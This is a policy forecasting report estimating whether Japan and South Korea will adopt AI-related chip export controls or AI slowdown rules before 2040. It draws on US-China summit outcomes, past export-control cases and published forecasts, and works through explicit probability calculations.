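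Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents the meeting as a step towards joint safety rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stresses their disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi wanting AI to remain under human control. Both accounts can be true if the guardrails are narrow. Bessent reported the most specific result the day after the meeting, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

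These steps resemble the start of a staged path that Scher and colleagues outlined in 2025. The first two stages include a joint declaration on responsible AI and secure lines between officials. In the second stage, the two governments would also tell each other where their data centres are and give warning of major training runs, but neither has announced anything of that kind. They would start negotiating the monitoring of chip production and limits on training only in the third stage, and would put both into force in the fourth.

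The United States and China are still competing. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. BigGo Finance notes that the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control. Those controls would restrict only what leaves China, so Chinese laboratories could carry on as before.

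## The likelihood of slowdown rules by 2040

Japan and South Korea have usually changed their chip rules after the United States changed its own. The table compares the main cases. Where nobody has published the date of an American request, the last column counts from the US rule that the change resembles.

| Case | Who acted first | Stated aim | Main target | Legal tool | Outside pressure | Time from US request to rule |
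|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2019: three chip chemicals | Japan | Better handling of sensitive goods | South Korea | METI guidelines | None | No US request |
| Japan, 2023: 23 types of equipment | United States | Preventing military use | China | Export list | US request | About 9 months |
| Japan, May 2025: AI chips and more equipment | United States | Security controls on emerging technology | China | Export list | US rules; Chinese threats against acting | About 6 months |
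| South Korea, February 2025: 21 items | United States | Matching international regimes | No single country | Export list | A US exemption it had missed | About 6 months |
| South Korea, July 2026: AI chips and equipment | United States | Matching international regimes | Probably China | Export list | US request | About 2 years, to the proposal |
| US rule on HBM, December 2024 | United States | Slowing Chinese AI chip production | China | FDPR | None on Washington | No Korean rule needed |
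| MATCH Act, still a bill on 8 December 2026 | US Congress | Making allied controls match | China | Threat of the FDPR | On Japan and probably South Korea | Up to 300 days after it becomes law |

### Fast in Tokyo, slow in Seoul

Both governments impose controls through lists that they can amend without a vote in parliament. They word the rules neutrally and let officials approve sales to China. None of the rules limits what domestic factories may make, and allies can still buy. Every case since 2023 with a clear target was therefore a rival-directed control.

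Japan and South Korea differ most clearly in speed. Japan's 2023 rule took about nine months, while South Korea needed about two years just to propose something similar. Park reports that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo also worried about provoking Beijing and hurting firms with many Chinese customers. But South Korea had more trade at stake and less to gain, because Washington already controlled exports of its HBM.

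South Korea moves faster when a measure costs its exporters little. Its February 2025 additions, mostly quantum computers and similar goods, came within six months of the US rule. It can also pass a new law when doing so protects its own firms. According to AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026), the National Assembly voted in February to extend espionage offences from acts involving North Korea to acts involving any foreign country. The change, made partly to protect chip technology, took effect in September.

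### Three questions with tests

Each question below asks whether a rule will be in force before 1 January 2040, the cut-off that several published forecasts use.

| Question | What counts as a yes | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Will the country adopt a rival-directed control that names AI? | A new or stricter export control whose legal text or official explanation mentions AI, with stricter licensing for China or another rival than for the United States | A chip control that no official document connects with AI |
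| (b) Will it adopt a general slowdown rule under an international agreement? | A binding limit on AI training, computing power, or the output of AI chips or their inputs, which applies at home and to allies and carries out the agreement | Safety tests, reports or registers without a limit |
| (c) Will it adopt a general slowdown rule without an agreement? | The same kind of limit with no agreement behind it | Power shortages, or delays that companies choose themselves |

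Japan's 2023 rule would not meet (a), because METI's summary of it does not mention AI. The 2025 entry for fast processors clearly covers AI chips, but it would meet (a) only if METI said so in its explanation.

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates unless the text names another forecaster. They are judgements, and the arithmetic only helps readers see where they might disagree.

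### A rival-directed control that names AI

METI has changed its controls on chips or chip-making equipment in each of the last four years, so Japan will probably have a dozen or more chances before 2040. Most packages will be too minor or too vague to count. Suppose that one in any given year has a 15% chance of tightening controls on China and mentioning AI. Over 13 years, the chance of at least one is

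1 − 0.85¹³ ≈ 88%

South Korea changes its list less often. At 12% a year, the same calculation gives 81%.

These results are a little too high if each ministry has a settled way of wording its rules. An official who avoided the word "AI" in 2023 to keep a rule neutral may still avoid it in 2033. But as AI becomes more important to armed forces, it also becomes easier to mention in a rule about military use. The estimates for (a) are therefore 85% for Japan and 80% for South Korea.

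Both governments have already signed a text that treats AI as something to protect from rivals. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026), including Japan and South Korea (박정민, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, 2026). They promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile actor a large military or intelligence advantage. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). It would not count as a slowdown rule, but a working group could easily draft a control that would.

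The United States has many ways to press Japan and South Korea for slowdown rules. *Trump's 300% tariff threat piles pressure on Samsung, SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Trump has renewed a threat of tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not build factories in the United States. Japan is negotiating the next round of a $550 billion investment pact with the United States, and *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reports that its trade minister expects AI and chips to be a major part of it. Neither the tariff threat nor the pact is about export controls, but a government that wants lower tariffs may offer tighter controls in return.

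If the official text also had to name China, the estimates would fall to perhaps 20% for Japan and 10% for South Korea. Most of that probability would come from the chance of a war over Taiwan, after which the governments would have little reason to use neutral wording.

### A general slowdown under an agreement

A yes to (b) would most likely require the United States and China to agree to limit AI, their agreement to cover the chip supply chain, and Japan or South Korea then to pass a law. The probability of a yes is the product of the chances of these three steps, each estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened.

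Three years of official talks have produced little that would count as the first step. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The most important result was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that even this was not a formal agreement. The 2026 talks added a channel for reporting incidents and another statement about military decisions, but no limit on AI development.

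Several groups of forecasters have considered related questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about a US-China treaty to control or monitor AI development (2024) and a newer one about an agreement to limit the most advanced AI. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a small play-money betting market. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is presented as a recommendation, but the authors' odds are given in an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* summarises the views of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation.

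| Source of the forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, mid-2025 | US-China treaty that controls or monitors AI, by 2030 | 19% |
| Metaculus, mid-2025 | The same, by 2040 | 40% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | US-China agreement to limit the most advanced AI, before 2029 | 9% |
| Manifold | International moratorium on the most advanced AI, by the end of 2033 | 23% |
| Plan A's authors, July 2026 | Plan A or something like it | 5–20% |
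| Swift Centre panel, December 2026 | Deliberate slowing delays AI that matches top experts by a year or more | 19% |

The forecasts for 2040 are tentative. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, a nearly identical question with only 19 forecasters, stood at 71% in January 2025. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the probability at 50% that October. A treaty that only monitored AI would also count there, but would not satisfy (b).

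The middle estimate for a US-China agreement that limits AI is 20%. That is the top of the range that Plan A's authors gave, because a much weaker deal than theirs would count. The low estimate is 8%, near the bottom of their range. The high estimate of 40% comes from the Metaculus forecast for 2029. A 9% chance over two and a half years grows to about 40% over thirteen and a half if the yearly rate stays the same:

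1 − 0.91^(13.5/2.5) ≈ 40%

The chance that such an agreement would cover chip supply is about 50%, with estimates ranging from 30% to 75%. Scher and colleagues propose that monitoring of production start with HBM, and Plan A would eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Two governments that believed this could inspect the data centres but not the factories, and would then need nothing from SK Hynix or Tokyo Electron.

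If the agreement did cover chip supply, Japan and South Korea would face pressure from their main military ally and one of their largest customers at once, and few governments would hold out for long against both. Their response would also depend on how much the deal would cost them. The draft by Scher and colleagues might cut HBM sales by two-thirds, whereas Plan A lets computing power keep growing under tradable caps, so Samsung and SK Hynix could still sell a lot of memory. The estimate for South Korea is slightly lower than for Japan because memory is so important to South Korea's economy and because Washington could use the FDPR instead of waiting for a Korean law.

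| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China agree to limit AI | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| The agreement covers chip supply | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Japan then legislates | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| South Korea then legislates | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| At least one of them legislates | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Result for Japan | 0.8% | 6% | 26% |
| Result for South Korea | 0.7% | 5% | 24% |
| Result for at least one | 1% | 7% | 27% |

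The low and high columns are extremes, since they assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. It is more informative to change one input at a time and keep the others at their middle values. The chance that at least one country adopts a rule then changes as follows:

| Input changed | With the low value | With the high value |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement | 3% | 14% |
| Coverage of chip supply | 4% | 11% |
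| Legislation in Japan or South Korea | 4% | 9% |

The US-China agreement matters most. Someone who wanted to improve this forecast should therefore study Washington and Beijing before Tokyo and Seoul.

Other international agreements, such as a pact among chip-making states without China, could also make the answer to (b) yes. This possibility adds about one percentage point, which brings the estimates for (b) to 7% for Japan, 6% for South Korea and 8% for at least one of them.

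### A general slowdown without an agreement

Neither Japan nor South Korea has much reason to slow AI alone. Their firms would lose sales while American and Chinese developers carried on, and no party in either parliament appears to want this. A cap on domestic training would barely affect AI worldwide, because developers elsewhere train nearly all of the most advanced models. Capping high-bandwidth memory or photoresist would have a large effect, but it would also anger every ally.

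Japan or South Korea would most likely adopt slowdown rules by copying the United States, which might limit its own developers without waiting for China. Metaculus gives a 39.9% chance of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050. That figure includes restrictions that come after 2040 or through an international agreement, so 20% seems reasonable for a unilateral US limit before 2040. If Japan had a 15% chance of copying that limit and South Korea a 10% chance, their overall chances of adopting rules this way would be 3% and 2%. The possibility of a domestic scandal or disaster might add a percentage point for each country.

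The Swift Centre forecasters thought American states were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI, but less able to delay it for long. That makes Japan less likely to copy American rules, since it would probably not restrict its industry just because California had done so.

| Question | Japan | South Korea | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rival-directed control that names AI | 85% | 80% | 90% |
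| (b) General slowdown rule under an agreement | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| (c) General slowdown rule without an agreement | 4% | 3% | 5% |

The chance that at least one of the two countries adopts any general slowdown rule is therefore about 12%, or one in eight.

### If the decisive years come before 2030

A rule adopted in the 2030s may come too late to affect the most dangerous stage of AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

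Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They projected this forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when limited to the runs that matched METR's estimate.

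The spread of these results and the group's record are both reasons for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up this large by November a chance of under 4%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the group has also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%.

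If Washington asked Japan for a new control today and Japan took as long as it did in 2023, the rule would take effect in September 2027. South Korea, at its previous pace, would not even propose a rule until the end of 2028. A control on equipment would then take still longer to reduce the supply of chips.

The chance of a general slowdown rule before 2029 is correspondingly small. The Metaculus forecast of 9% for a US-China agreement, combined with the middle values for the other two inputs, gives

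9% × 50% × 70% ≈ 3%

and the true figure is probably nearer 2%, since an agreement signed in late 2028 would leave no time for a new law.

Short timelines also make governments more worried, so they might act faster than they have before. The Swift Centre panel was split on whether government orders would cause at least a month's delay to AI that matches top experts, with four forecasters giving 25–30% and four giving 55–70%. Oscar reports that the lower group tended to have the shortest timelines. They apparently expected AI to arrive before governments could do much about it.

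A later rule could still be useful. Kokotajlo argues that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on how much computing power exists, so if a deal collapsed after several years of chip production, the race would resume much faster than before. To avoid this, Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal. Limiting HBM output in the meantime would leave fewer to destroy.

### What could change the odds

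An AI disaster is the event most likely to raise the chance of a general slowdown. The middle estimate of 20% for a US-China agreement assumes a 30% chance of a disaster before 2040 that is bad enough to change policy in both capitals. After such a disaster, the chance of an agreement might be 40%, and without one about 11%:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11% ≈ 20%

With the other inputs unchanged, the chance that Japan or South Korea adopts a rule under a US-China agreement would be 14% with the disaster and 4% without it. However, Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance that policy would still be insufficient after AI had killed more than a million people. The effect would also depend on the disaster's cause. An accident at an American company might lead the US and China to cooperate, whereas an AI-run cyberattack that Washington blamed on Beijing would make controls aimed at a rival more likely.

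US policy could change in either direction. In December 2025 Trump agreed to license Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. Brookings reports that sales to China were capped at half the quantity sold to American customers, with 25% of the price going to the US government. Brookings expected further loosening. Instead, Washington tightened its rules, and by late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China and four South-East Asian countries, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which relays reports from The Verge.

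Such swings make it risky for an ally to copy the United States. Park argues that mixed signals over chip sales to China have made American efforts less credible. A Japanese toolmaker that gave up Chinese customers in 2025 to match a US policy might have seen Nvidia get permission a few months later to sell there. If the United States permanently dropped its AI controls on China, the estimates for (a) might fall to 50% for Japan and 35% for South Korea. Japan's would fall less because Japan has its own quarrel with China.

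A reversal in favour of slowing AI would have a larger effect on (b) and (c). Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The Swift Centre panel's estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%, partly because its members disagreed about how quickly China would catch up. A president who accepted Kokotajlo's view could ask Tokyo and Seoul for help without waiting for Beijing.

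Pax Silica, the US-led group behind the San Francisco Declaration, could now host a pact among chip-making states. 박정민 reports that the Netherlands was also due to sign the new declaration. Together, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States could restrict most of the equipment and memory that advanced AI needs. But the group's purpose conflicts with a general slowdown. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* begins with a commitment to prosperity and technological progress, and later describes AI as a historic opportunity for growth. Members would agree much more readily to withhold goods from China than to produce fewer of them.

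Chinese self-sufficiency would lower the odds of every kind of rule, because Japanese and Korean goods would matter less. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* describes Beijing as focused on replacing American chips with its own. If Beijing succeeds, the chance that a US-China agreement covers chip supply might drop from 50% to 35%. That would reduce the chance of a rule under such an agreement from 7% to 5%.

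Dependence on chip revenue has a similar effect. If AI spending keeps growing, a limit on chip production will cost Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron more each year, and their governments will demand more in return for accepting it. If this lowered the chance of at least one government legislating from 70% to 50%, the 7% estimate would also fall to 5%. A crash in AI spending would make a limit cheaper, but if spending crashed because AI had stopped improving, few people would still want a limit.
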